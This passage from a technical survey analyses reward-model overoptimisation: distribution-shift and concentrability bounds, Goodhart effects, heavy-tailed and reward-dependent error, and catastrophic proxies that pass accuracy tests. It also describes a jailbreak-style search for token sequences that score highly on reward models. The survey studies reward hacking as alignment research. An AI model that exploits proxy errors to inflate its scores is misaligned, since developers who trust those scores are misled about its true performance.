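Adding a constant to every proxy reward leaves this limit unchanged, as it should for a reward model with no natural zero. The limit depends on the variance of the error, which falls to a quarter if the error is halved everywhere. But W_path can grow exponentially with β, so the limit can still be large under strong optimisation even when the error is small.

### Reward models under distribution shift

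A reward model meets new prompts as well as new responses once a system is in use. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, extend the chi-squared bound to cover both. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a language model against a reward model.) Let L be the reward model's mean squared error over the prompts and responses in its training data. For any fixed policy π, they show that

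|V̂(π) − V(π)| ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √L,

where the chi-squared divergence now compares the prompt–response pairs that occur in use with those in the training data. They call √(1 + χ²) the coverage coefficient. It is the square root of the quantity to which Huang and colleagues give that name. Any KL penalty in the objective is the same under the true reward and the proxy, so it cancels.

The result assumes that both rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that L is bounded. It also assumes that every pair that can occur in use had some probability under the training distribution, and that the chi-squared divergence is finite. If users ask a kind of question that the preference data could never have contained, the density ratio is infinite for those questions and the theorem gives no limit.

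The coefficient is at most the product of a part for prompts and a part for responses. Suppose coding questions make up 1% of the prompts in the preference data and 50% in use. The prompt part is then √(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99), or about 5. If the trained policy's responses contribute a factor of 10 on the worst prompt, the coefficient can reach 50. A root-mean-square error of 0.02 in training then allows an overestimate of 1, which is the whole scale.

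Tang and colleagues include this term, along with two others, in a limit on the difference between the score that developers measure and the true objective. One of the others is sampling error, which comes from using finitely many prompts and responses. The other comes from clipping, a common practice of cutting off extreme log density ratios when estimating the KL penalty. Using more evaluation prompts reduces the sampling error but not the reward-shift term, so a developer can measure the proxy value more precisely without learning how far it is from the true value.

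The reward-shift term has two limitations. L measures error against the true reward, which usually cannot be recovered from the pairwise choices used to train a reward model. The inequality also covers only one policy's overestimate, so limiting the gap requires a second coefficient, for the policy that would have been best.

### Where the idea comes from

Reinforcement learning researchers derived this kind of limit two decades earlier, for a different purpose. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy from a fixed record of past experience. It typically estimates the long-run value of actions from the record, then chooses the actions with the highest estimated value. The estimate corresponds to the proxy, and the distribution of the record to the reference policy.

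Early guarantees depended on the largest error in any state. In *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, Munos (2003) pointed out that such guarantees had limited practical use because methods such as linear regression minimise an average squared error, and he derived guarantees that depend on such averages instead. In *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration*, Szepesvari and Munos (2005) called uniform accuracy over all states unrealistic and unnecessary.

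Guarantees based on average error depend on a *concentrability coefficient*, which measures how far any policy can concentrate on situations that are rare in the data. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple version and credit the original definition to Munos's 2003 paper. Their coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all policies and steps, between the density of a state-action pair under the policy at that step and its density in the data. It is the W of the density-ratio bound, taken over every available policy, and the amount of data their guarantees require grows in proportion to it. They also show that some such restriction is necessary. If the environment's dynamics can be anything, then even with the most favourable data distribution there are problems that no method can solve with a polynomial amount of data.

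Later work introduced other versions. *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses a separate coefficient for each number of steps m, equal to the largest density ratio after any m policies in succession. Such ratios can grow quickly with m. The paper traces this coefficient to Munos's *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (2007). Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári showed in *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (2010) that the loss depends on the expected squared density ratio, the quantity in the chi-squared bound.

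Covering every policy is a strict requirement. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) illustrates this with a choice between two slot-machine arms. The good arm should be easy to find because the past policy mostly pulled it. But some policy always pulls the bad arm, and if that arm accounts for one pull in 1,000 in the data, C is 1,000. A standard guarantee requires this much coverage because of the asymmetry in the gap. Data on one good policy is enough to keep the underrating small, but ruling out a large overestimate takes data on every policy that the optimiser might choose.

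### The worst case and the usual one

Under strong optimisation, the bounds are often too large to be informative. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Since 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), a policy 10 nats from the reference has an average squared density ratio of at least 22,000. The chi-squared bound is then at least 14.8, although no overestimate on this scale can exceed 1. The bound reaches 1 and stops being informative by the time the policy is 4.6 nats from the reference, though a policy beyond that point might still be excellent.

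The density-ratio bound is loose partly because it ignores the direction of the errors. When the worthless responses in the worked example score −1.1 instead of 1.1, they cause almost no loss, but the bound at 1,000 draws is still 1.1. The KL bound does change, because it uses signed errors. When no output is overrated, the average of exp(te) is at most 1, and the KL bound falls to zero as t increases. Using the KL bound this way requires knowing the distribution of the errors, which is much more information than their average.

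The limits also assume that optimisation moves probability towards the errors as efficiently as possible. A real optimiser follows the proxy, which mixes true reward with error, so much of the probability it moves may go to outputs that really are better. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their results may therefore be conservative.

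Buckman and colleagues expect the worst case to be common. They argue that most real tasks have a vast number of bad policies and only a few good ones, and that data is too scarce to estimate the value of most of them accurately. An optimiser will then find some policies whose proxy value is too high, and the one it picks will probably be bad, because most policies are. As support, they cite widespread reports of overestimation on deep reinforcement learning benchmarks, typically alongside poor performance.

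The argument is plausible for its own setting, where the optimiser can choose any policy and takes sparse data at face value. It applies less well to light optimisation of an already competent system. Best-of-16 chooses among 16 ordinary outputs of the reference policy, most of which may be good. If the average error is 0.001, its overestimate cannot exceed 0.016.

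## How does the shape of the error distribution change the outcome?

The worst-case limits allow for errors that occur wherever they do the most damage. If each output's error is instead random and unrelated to how good the output is, the result of optimisation depends on the shape of the error distribution, above all on how often very large errors occur.

### Normal error

Let the true rewards of the reference policy's outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance a, and let the errors follow an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and variance b. An output worth v needs an error of exactly s − v to score s. Among outputs with proxy reward s, the density of v is therefore proportional to

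exp(−v²/2a) × exp(−(s − v)²/2b).

Completing the square in v turns this into a normal density with mean

E[r* | r̂ = s] = k × s, where k = a/(a + b).

The fraction k is the squared correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and it is the same at every score. The true value of best-of-n is therefore k times its proxy value, however many draws there are. With a = b = 1, k is one half:

| Draws n | Proxy value | True value | True value with a perfect proxy |
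|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The true value of the chosen output is always lower than its score, but it keeps rising with more draws. The same is true of the exponential tilt, which raises the proxy value to β(a + b) and the true value to βa at a KL divergence of β²(a + b)/2. The true value therefore grows in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

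The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this disappointment the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. It is the winner's curse from auctions, applied to any choice between estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky combined the idea with Goodhart's law and called the result "Goodhart's curse". His Arbital entry also records Scott Garrabrant's observation that, in the normally distributed case, the highest scorer is overrated but still the best choice.

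The standard Bayesian remedy shrinks each estimate towards a prior expectation. When every option has the same error variance, this corrects the forecast by multiplying it by k but doesn't change which option is chosen. When the variances differ, it can change the choice. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth 10 each and their estimates have a standard deviation of 2, while another five are worth −20 each and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time. Under a normal prior with the mean (−5) and standard deviation (15) of these ten actions' values, an estimate of 150 from the noisy group shrinks to −1.6, while an estimate of 10 from the precise group shrinks only to 9.7. The remedy depends on a sound prior and sound variances, and a wide enough search will also find options for which those are wrong.

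In their 2018 taxonomy of Goodhart effects, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this kind of shortfall *regressional*. The proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so high scorers regress towards the mean. They call a failure *extremal* when optimisation leaves the range in which the correlation held. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates regressional failure with a basketball team that picks its players on height alone, and calls it the easiest kind to beat because Bayesian shrinkage deals with it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. The worked example with worthless responses is extremal, since the proxy is exact for scores up to 1 and wrong for every score above that.

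Independent error can only cause regressional failure, but for some error distributions, regression alone can cancel the whole benefit of optimisation.

### Light and heavy tails

The tail of an error distribution is the probability P(e > t) that the error e exceeds t, for large t. A tail is *heavy* if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(ct) × P(e > t) grows without limit for every c > 0. Power-law and log-normal distributions have heavy tails, normal distributions have light tails, and the exponential distribution is on the border.

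To see why this matters, suppose half of all outputs are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and keep only those that score at least s. A good output needs an error of s − 1 to pass, and a worthless one needs an error of s. The share of good outputs among those that pass therefore depends on how much rarer an error of s is than an error of s − 1:

| Minimum score s | Normal error (standard deviation 1) | Exponential error, P(e > t) = exp(−t) | Power-law error, P(e > t) = t⁻² for t ≥ 1 |
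|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 73.1% | 64.0% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 73.1% | 59.0% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73.1% | 55.2% |
| 100 | 100% | 73.1% | 50.5% |

With normal error, the one point that a good output contributes matters more as scores rise, because each further unit of error is rarer than the last. With exponential error, that point always raises the odds that an output is good by a factor of e. With power-law error, it hardly matters at high scores, because errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally common, so selecting for a high score becomes little better than choosing at random.

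A more accurate proxy has the same problem. If every power-law error shrinks by a factor of 100, the average error falls from 2 to 0.02, but the last column stays the same. Scores above 2 become 10,000 times rarer, so reaching them takes far more draws.

Gui and colleagues prove the general version for true rewards within a fixed range and independent error. As n grows, the true value of best-of-n approaches the maximum if the error is normal, the reference policy's average if the error's tail is heavy, and a level between the two if the tail is exponential. They simulated this with up to 512 draws and Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed but have lighter tails as the "degrees of freedom" increase. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true value rose and then fell at all six correlations they tried. With 30, it was still rising at 512 draws, although the theorem implies that it must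 eventually fall.

If the error is independent of the true value, optimisation can lose all its gains, but it cannot cause harm in the sense defined earlier, because the average true value never falls below its starting point, whatever the error's tail. An output worth v passes the bar s with probability P(e ≥ s − v), which never falls as v rises. Better outputs therefore pass at least as often as worse ones, and the average true value among those that pass is at least V(π_ref). The same holds for best-of-n and the exponential tilt, because both give more weight to higher scores and so are equivalent to mixing selections made with different bars.

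### The correlation among top scorers

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same model in different terms, with a measure equal to a goal plus an independent discrepancy. It examines how the correlation between measure and goal changes when only the top share α of scores is considered.

The shape of the error distribution affects how far outputs that pass a high proxy threshold exceed it, and so how the proxy correlates with the true goal among those outputs. A worse output needs a larger error to pass. With normal errors, the average overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, so worse outputs only just pass and the correlation stays positive. With exponential errors, the average overshoot is the same whatever error is required. If the goal lies in a fixed range, the correlation is then exactly zero once the threshold is high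 enough. With power-law errors, the average overshoot grows in proportion to the required error, so the highest scores tend to belong to the worse outputs and the correlation turns negative. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a vanishing correlation a "weak" Goodhart's law and a negative one a "strong" Goodhart's law. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, the correlation can fall to about −0.5 before it rises back towards zero.

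One can safely select far more narrowly when the error is normal than when it follows a power law. Suppose the overall correlation between the proxy and the goal is 0.99. By the paper's rules of thumb, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive with power-law error, whereas with normal error the correlation holds up until about the top one in 50 billion. The 14% figure applies to a goal with a fixed range. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation among top scorers tends to 1, because an extreme score nearly always means an extreme goal value. If the error's tail is heavier, the correlation eventually becomes negative, though in one of the paper's examples this happens only around the top one in four million.

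They had no theorem for a log-normal discrepancy. In their computation, the expected value of the goal rose, fell and rose again, but they warn that the numerics may be unreliable. Gui and colleagues' theorem covers this distribution and implies that any second rise is temporary.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "harmful" to mean that further selection lowers the goal from the level it had reached. With independent error, the goal still ends no lower than it began.

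The researchers suspect that heavy-tailed discrepancies arise when an algorithm changes its environment. In a small simulation, a recommender serves a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already watched, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate recommenders, the correlation between the measure and the goal was 0.8. The best candidate scored 56,539 on the goal, while the candidate that scored highest on the measure scored only 986 on the goal. The researchers call this evidence suggestive but not compelling, which seems right because the model has only one user and one adjustable parameter.

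### Enormous proxy rewards at almost no KL divergence

Training can shift probability more selectively than thresholds or best-of-n, and developers usually limit that shift with a KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that this penalty fails when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed.

Take an error that exceeds t with probability t⁻², as before. Errors above one million then have probability 10⁻¹² under the reference policy. Now build a policy that produces these outputs with probability 0.001 and leaves the relative proportions of everything else alone. Its KL divergence is

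0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log(0.999/(1 − 10⁻¹²)) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.020 nats.

(Dropping the terms that reduce the KL divergence gives a simple upper bound of 0.001 × log 10¹² ≈ 0.028.) One output in a thousand now has an error above a million, and such errors average two million, so the proxy value rises by about 2,000. If the error were normal with standard deviation 1, the KL bound would limit the overestimate to 0.2 for a policy 0.020 nats away.

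This effect is stronger further out in the tail. Giving a probability of one in a million to errors above 10¹² adds about two million to the proxy value but only 0.00004 nats to the KL divergence. Moving probability to an error raises the proxy value in proportion to its size, but raises the KL divergence only in proportion to the logarithm of its rarity. If the tail is heavy, the gain in proxy value always outgrows the increase in KL divergence eventually. The chi-squared divergence is much larger, and is already about a million for the policy with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats.

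Kwa and colleagues prove that if a proxy reward is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for every target M and every ε > 0, some policy has a proxy value above M and a KL divergence below ε. The result also applies to language models, which generate text one token at a time and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. It does not require the error to be independent of the true reward.

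That theorem concerns only the proxy value. A second theorem covers the true value. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy's average true reward must approach the reference policy's as the KL divergence between them goes to zero. If true rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, a policy 0.020 nats away can differ from the reference policy by at most 0.2 in true value, while its proxy value is 2,000 higher. Some policies therefore have enormous proxy rewards but almost no improvement in true value, which is what "catastrophic" means in the paper. The argument does not prove that such policies are worse than the reference policy, and it does not cover cases where the true reward is itself heavy-tailed.

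Whether training would find these policies is also unproved. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the usual KL-penalised objective has no maximum, whatever the size of the penalty, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence both keep growing, which could let the true value grow as well. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits an error, and how large an error it exploits. Once the proxy value is very large, giving up some quality frees more of the KL allowance than exploiting errors less often would. This argument is informal, but it matches their proof that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true reward's and the two are independent, keeping only outputs above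 an ever higher proxy score brings the true value back to its starting point.

For independent light-tailed error, they prove instead that the true value grows without limit as the KL penalty is relaxed, provided the true reward has no upper limit. The exponential tilt explains why. Because r̂ = r* + e, the weight exp(βr̂) equals exp(βr*) × exp(βe), so when r* and e are independent, tilting by their sum is the same as tilting each separately. The error's distribution shifts upwards, which produces the overestimate and uses up KL divergence without raising the true reward. The true reward still has exactly the distribution it would have with a perfect proxy and the same β.

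### Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling-7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, a standard measure of how heavy a tail is. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

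Random sampling rarely reaches an extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method from jailbreak research. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it (a log-probability of about −1,340). A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, whereas the construction gives enormous gains for a small divergence.

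This is good evidence against a pronounced heavy tail in those two models. It is indirect evidence about their errors, because the researchers measured the proxy reward and not the difference between the proxy and the true reward. It also cannot exclude a rare component that a few tens of thousands of samples would miss. (Strictly speaking, a model with a finite context has finitely many possible inputs, so its rewards have a maximum and cannot be heavy-tailed at all. The practical question is whether they look heavy-tailed over a wide enough range.)

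*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) suggests caution about any such estimate. Zhou measured a related quantity, the toxicity scores of texts from four open language models. The tail index is zero for an exponential-like tail, positive for a heavy one and negative for one with a hard upper limit. On the raw scores, which are probabilities between 0 and 1, the estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean a very heavy tail, but three of the four fits failed a goodness-of-fit test. After a logit transformation, which removes the limits at 0 and 1, all four fits passed and the index was between −0.18 and 0, so the heavy tail had come from the scale. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.

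The meaning of "heavy tail" also varies between papers. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales the proxy's scores for each prompt to lie between 0 and 1, then applies the Hill estimator to them. A heavy tail in this sense means that many responses to the prompt score close to the maximum, which can happen even when the proxy makes no errors.

Two other recent datasets bear more directly on the error because they record which responses were correct. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six highly ranked open reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more, with one of the six reward models a partial exception. Gui and colleagues examined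 13 reward models on five tasks. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as accurate as the average response. The other six were all on one set of programming problems, and in some of them accuracy declined from the first extra draw. One of the reward models that failed was Starling-7B, apparently the model whose scores had looked light-tailed to Kwa and colleagues. Independent error cannot make best-of-n less accurate than choosing at random, so the errors in these cases must depend on whether the response is correct.

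### When the error depends on the true reward

Strong selection can return almost only worthless outputs even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero for good and worthless outputs alike. This happens in the earlier example, where outputs are worth 1 or 0 and the error is normal, if the worthless outputs have slightly noisier scores, with a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 1. Good outputs then make up 74% of those that score above 2, 66% of those above 4, and half of those above 5. Above 10, only about one in 5,000 is good.

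Yano and colleagues derive the condition for this. If correct and incorrect answers both have normally distributed scores, best-of-n at first helps and finally fails whenever correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones the larger spread. They estimate that incorrect answers catch up after roughly

exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

draws. This is a rough guide. It gives about 3,000 in the example, while a more careful count puts the crossover in the tens of thousands. But the exponential shows how sensitive the crossover is. With a standard deviation of 1.5 for the worthless outputs, the estimate falls to 7, and with 1.1 it exceeds 10²¹. The difference in spread that they found in real reward models could therefore be disastrous or irrelevant, depending on its exact size.

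Gui and colleagues prove a more general result for normal error whose variance changes with the true reward. As n grows, the true reward approaches whichever level has the noisiest scores. A higher true reward raises the scores by a fixed amount, but a larger spread stretches them, and far enough into the tail the stretching always has the greater effect. In one simulation where this caused the true reward to decline, the proxy still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

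Making a proxy more accurate can even worsen the true outcome. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true rewards are normal with standard deviation 1. If every output has independent normal error with standard deviation 2, the average true reward of the selected outputs rises without limit as the proxy score required for selection rises. If the error is then removed from every output whose true reward is outside the range −1 to 1, the proxy becomes exact for the best and worst outputs, but a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large error. The average true reward now tends to 1, because within the noisy range the outputs with true rewards near 1 need the smallest errors to be selected. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the example still supports their point because the average true reward no longer rises without limit.

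One formula covers all these cases for the exponential tilt. Raising β slightly changes the average of any quantity at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward, so

dV/dβ = Cov(r*, r̂) = Var(r*) + Cov(r*, e),

with the variance and covariances taken under the current policy, not the reference policy. Further optimisation lowers the true value exactly when the error is negatively related to the true reward, strongly enough to outweigh the variation in true reward that is left. A positive correlation under the reference policy guarantees only that the first step helps.

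If the true reward and the error are jointly normal, the covariances do not change as β increases, so a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the true reward keeps helping however large β becomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for thresholds. With c for the covariance between true reward and error, the fraction k becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). It can exceed 1 when c is sufficiently negative, in which case the true reward of top scorers is higher than their scores. Dependence between true reward and error therefore causes the failure only when it appears mainly at high scores.

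When errors are heavy-tailed and depend on the goal, selection can leave the goal far below its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the error has a mean of zero and the same small variance at every level of the goal, but a heavier tail where the goal is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the expected goal falls to minus infinity. Checking the measure's average and spread separately for good, mediocre and terrible options would not reveal the problem. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, low values of the goal tend to come with large errors, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum. In this example, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

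Kwa and colleagues doubt that the error is independent of the true reward in practice. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, yet Leo Gao and colleagues had seen the true reward decline under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues suggest that dependence explains the decline, because a policy optimised towards high error may also produce features that people actively dislike. The data on incorrect answers also suggest dependence. For current reward models, whether bad outputs have noisier scores than good ones looks like a more pressing question than whether the tail is heavier than exponential.

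### Do bounded scores remove the problem?

Limiting the scores to a fixed range rules out the construction with 0.020 nats. If no score can exceed 1,000, moving a probability of 0.001 adds at most about 1 to the proxy value. Kwa and colleagues therefore list a bounded reward as a way to prevent the catastrophe they describe. The limit has to apply to each output's score. Squashing only the average leaves the problem in place, because a policy can then get nearly the maximum reward with almost no KL divergence, and improving anything else would add almost nothing.

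For best-of-n, the effect of limiting the scores depends on the method. A smooth squashing function, such as the logistic curve, preserves the order of the scores, so it does not change which output is chosen. Clipping creates ties, which best-of-n breaks at random. In the earlier example with power-law error, clipping every score above 2 to 2 means that, once n is large enough, best-of-n chooses at random among the outputs that reached 2, and 80% of these are good. With the clip at 10, only 55% are. Clipping therefore limits selection, and setting the threshold well requires knowing where the proxy stops being informative.

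Clipping rewards can also discard information that matters. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent whose actual profits are heavy-tailed. With clipped rewards, the agent would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

Bounding the scores does not prevent errors of ordinary size on bad outputs. In the worked example, the worthless responses cause harm with a score of only 1.1.

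## Can a nearly correct proxy lead to the worst outcome, and how likely is that?

In the worked example, best-of-n with enough draws returned only worthless responses, which sit at the lowest point on the true scale. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a proxy must be to rule that out. They build on a 2009 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that optimising the world for a slightly altered version of human values would leave almost nothing of worth. In their model, researchers train an agent until its proxy passes some test of closeness to the true reward, then let the agent optimise the world.

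### What counts as a catastrophic proxy

Cross and colleagues define an *optimiser* as any rule that takes a proxy, a starting distribution and a level of power k, and returns a new distribution over states of the world. The starting distribution must give every region some probability. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and as k rises the average proxy reward never falls. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states whose proxy reward is close to the maximum, and the average proxy reward approaches the maximum. These last two conditions are equivalent when rewards are bounded. When rewards are unbounded, the condition on probability excludes policies that gain an enormous average reward from one output in a thousand and leave the rest unchanged.

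Best-of-n sampling and the exponential tilt both qualify as optimisers, and so does a rule that jumps straight to a top-scoring state.

A proxy is *η-catastrophic* if, for any starting distribution and any optimiser, the true value is at most η in the limit of unlimited power. It is *catastrophic* if η is the lowest possible true reward.

This definition is strict because a proxy counts as catastrophic only if every optimiser fails. If a proxy gives its top score to both the best state and the worst one, some optimisers will settle on the best, so the proxy is not catastrophic. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?* (2026), Cross's informal post about the work, compares this to letting the researchers choose the optimiser. A test could therefore exclude every catastrophic proxy and still pass others that lead to disaster with some optimisers.

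### One misjudged state

In the simplest version of the model, the world has finitely many states, both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which they differ. If the true rewards are not all equal and no state has a true reward of 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that allows at least one error. One such proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at the worst state, which it scores 1. That state has the highest proxy reward, so every optimiser ends there.

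Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If all four settings start out equally likely, the exponential tilt lowers the true value from 0.5 to 0.26 at β = 10 and to 0.006 at β = 50.

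With only four settings, this proxy is a poor approximation of the true reward by most standards. Its average error is 0.25, and the correlation between the two is slightly negative. But each added switch doubles the number of settings. Twenty switches have about a million settings, so a proxy that misjudges only one of them is almost perfect on average. Best-of-n with random settings would need about 730,000 draws for an even chance of finding the crash. A planner that can work out which setting scores highest would choose the crash however rare it is.

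A catastrophic proxy needs more errors if some states are perfect. Because no state can score above 1, the proxy has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate a worst one. If 100 out of 1,000 states are perfect, that takes 101 errors, or a disagreement rate of 10.1%, assuming the true reward takes at least three different values. If a reward model can score states above 1, one error is again enough, such as giving the worst state a score of 2.

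### A thin spike

In the second version of the model, a state of the world is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, and the true and proxy rewards both vary continuously and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The test samples states from some smooth distribution and ignores differences between the two rewards of up to a tolerance τ, as a test reasonably might. A proxy passes if the probability of a larger difference is less than d. Cross and colleagues prove that for every true reward, every positive τ and d below 1, and every sampling density, a catastrophic proxy passes.

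The construction first flattens the extremes of the true reward, raising every value below a small number λ to λ and lowering every value above 1 − λ to 1 − λ. If λ is at most half the tolerance, this change is too small to fail the test, but no state scores 1 any more. The construction then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at a state where the true reward is 0. It also adds a spike that falls to 0 at some other state, because every reward in the model must cover the full range. Finally, it narrows both spikes until the test has a probability of less than d of sampling either one. The resulting proxy passes the test, but its only maximum is at the worst possible state.

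For example, suppose the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, sampled uniformly, and the true reward of x is x. The tolerance is 0.01 and the disagreement rate is 0.001. If λ = 0.005 and the spikes extend 0.0003 from their centres, the proxy is within 0.005 of the true reward on 99.9% of states. Its average error is about 0.0003, but its highest score is at x = 0, the state with the lowest true reward.

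Undirected search needs many draws to find this flaw. Only about 1.5 states in a million are high enough on the spike to outscore the good states near x = 1, so best-of-n needs around 460,000 draws to pick the spike half the time. Until it draws one of those states, its result is nearly perfect.

Always testing the worst state would rule out a fully catastrophic proxy, but it would not help much, because a spike in the proxy right beside that state could still bring the true value arbitrarily close to zero.

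By the 2δ guarantee, a small enough limit on the error at every state rules out the worst proxies. Cross accepts this in the post but doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, because a change in a tiny region can greatly alter the largest error. True value is therefore "fragile" when closeness is measured by average error or disagreement rate, but not when the error is kept small enough at every state.

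### Omitting an attribute and misjudging its worth

Spikes are an artificial kind of error. A designer is more likely to leave something out of the proxy, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses that case. In its model, the true reward increases with each of several attributes of the world, while the proxy increases with only some of them. A resource constraint prevents all the attributes from rising together, and each attribute has a minimum value.

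If the optimisation converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because lowering an omitted attribute frees resources to raise one that the proxy counts.

This need not be disastrous. Suppose two attributes, s₁ and s₂, must satisfy s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, and the proxy counts only s₁. If the true reward is s₁ + s₂, each unit taken from s₂ adds a unit to s₁ and nothing is lost. But suppose the true reward is

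−exp(−s₁) − exp(−s₂),

so that further gains in an attribute matter less and less, while further losses matter more and more. The best available value is −2, with both attributes at 0. If s₂ can fall to −1, optimising the proxy lowers the true value to −3.1. If it can fall to −5, the true value is −148.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem makes both conditions precise. The first is that, for any level of true reward, the feasible states that reach this level form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that the minimum value of some omitted attribute is low enough. When both hold, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings the true reward below any chosen level, though how low the minimum must be depends on that level.

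They illustrate the model with a content platform that wants ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The true reward is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the proxy counts only the first two. As the platform optimises the proxy, the true reward rises at first, then levels off and falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the best mix gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. The proxy's optimum gives ad revenue and engagement quality about 7.1 each and the other two zero, for a total of 14.1. Reaching that optimum therefore lowers the true reward only if the platform started above 14.1, and the floor of zero keeps the loss well short of unlimited.

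Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss in their model. The first is for the agent to keep every omitted attribute at its current level. A suitably chosen proxy then rises only when the true reward rises, but in practice it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody wrote down. The second is for the designer to keep changing the proxy so that it counts whichever attributes matter most at the moment. This guarantees improvement if the agent never lowers an omitted attribute without a benefit to the proxy and moves slowly enough for the designer to react. Under standard curvature assumptions, combining the two approaches converges to the best possible state.

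Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) also discusses when maximising a proxy is harmful. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth finds the 2021 result insightful but thinks it considers too narrow a range of proxies, because a proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true reward.

Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with all the same attributes as the true reward but trade them off differently. Optimising such a proxy always leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the states where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that, if the feasible attribute levels are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some state on the frontier has a true reward of η or less. The worst outcome such a proxy can cause is therefore the frontier state with the lowest true reward.

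The frontier can still include very bad states. In the example with exponentials, suppose neither attribute can fall below −5. The proxy s₁ + 0.99 × s₂ gives the attributes nearly equal weight, as the true reward does around the best state. But the proxy rises by 0.01 for every unit moved from s₂ to s₁, and it doesn't account for the growing harm from lowering s₂. Optimising it therefore pushes s₂ down to −5, and the true value falls to −148, just as when the proxy ignored s₂. Including every attribute in the proxy gives little protection if the proxy doesn't reflect how their importance changes.

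Cross and colleagues give the example of a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. For some proxies of this kind, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and abandon satisfaction completely.

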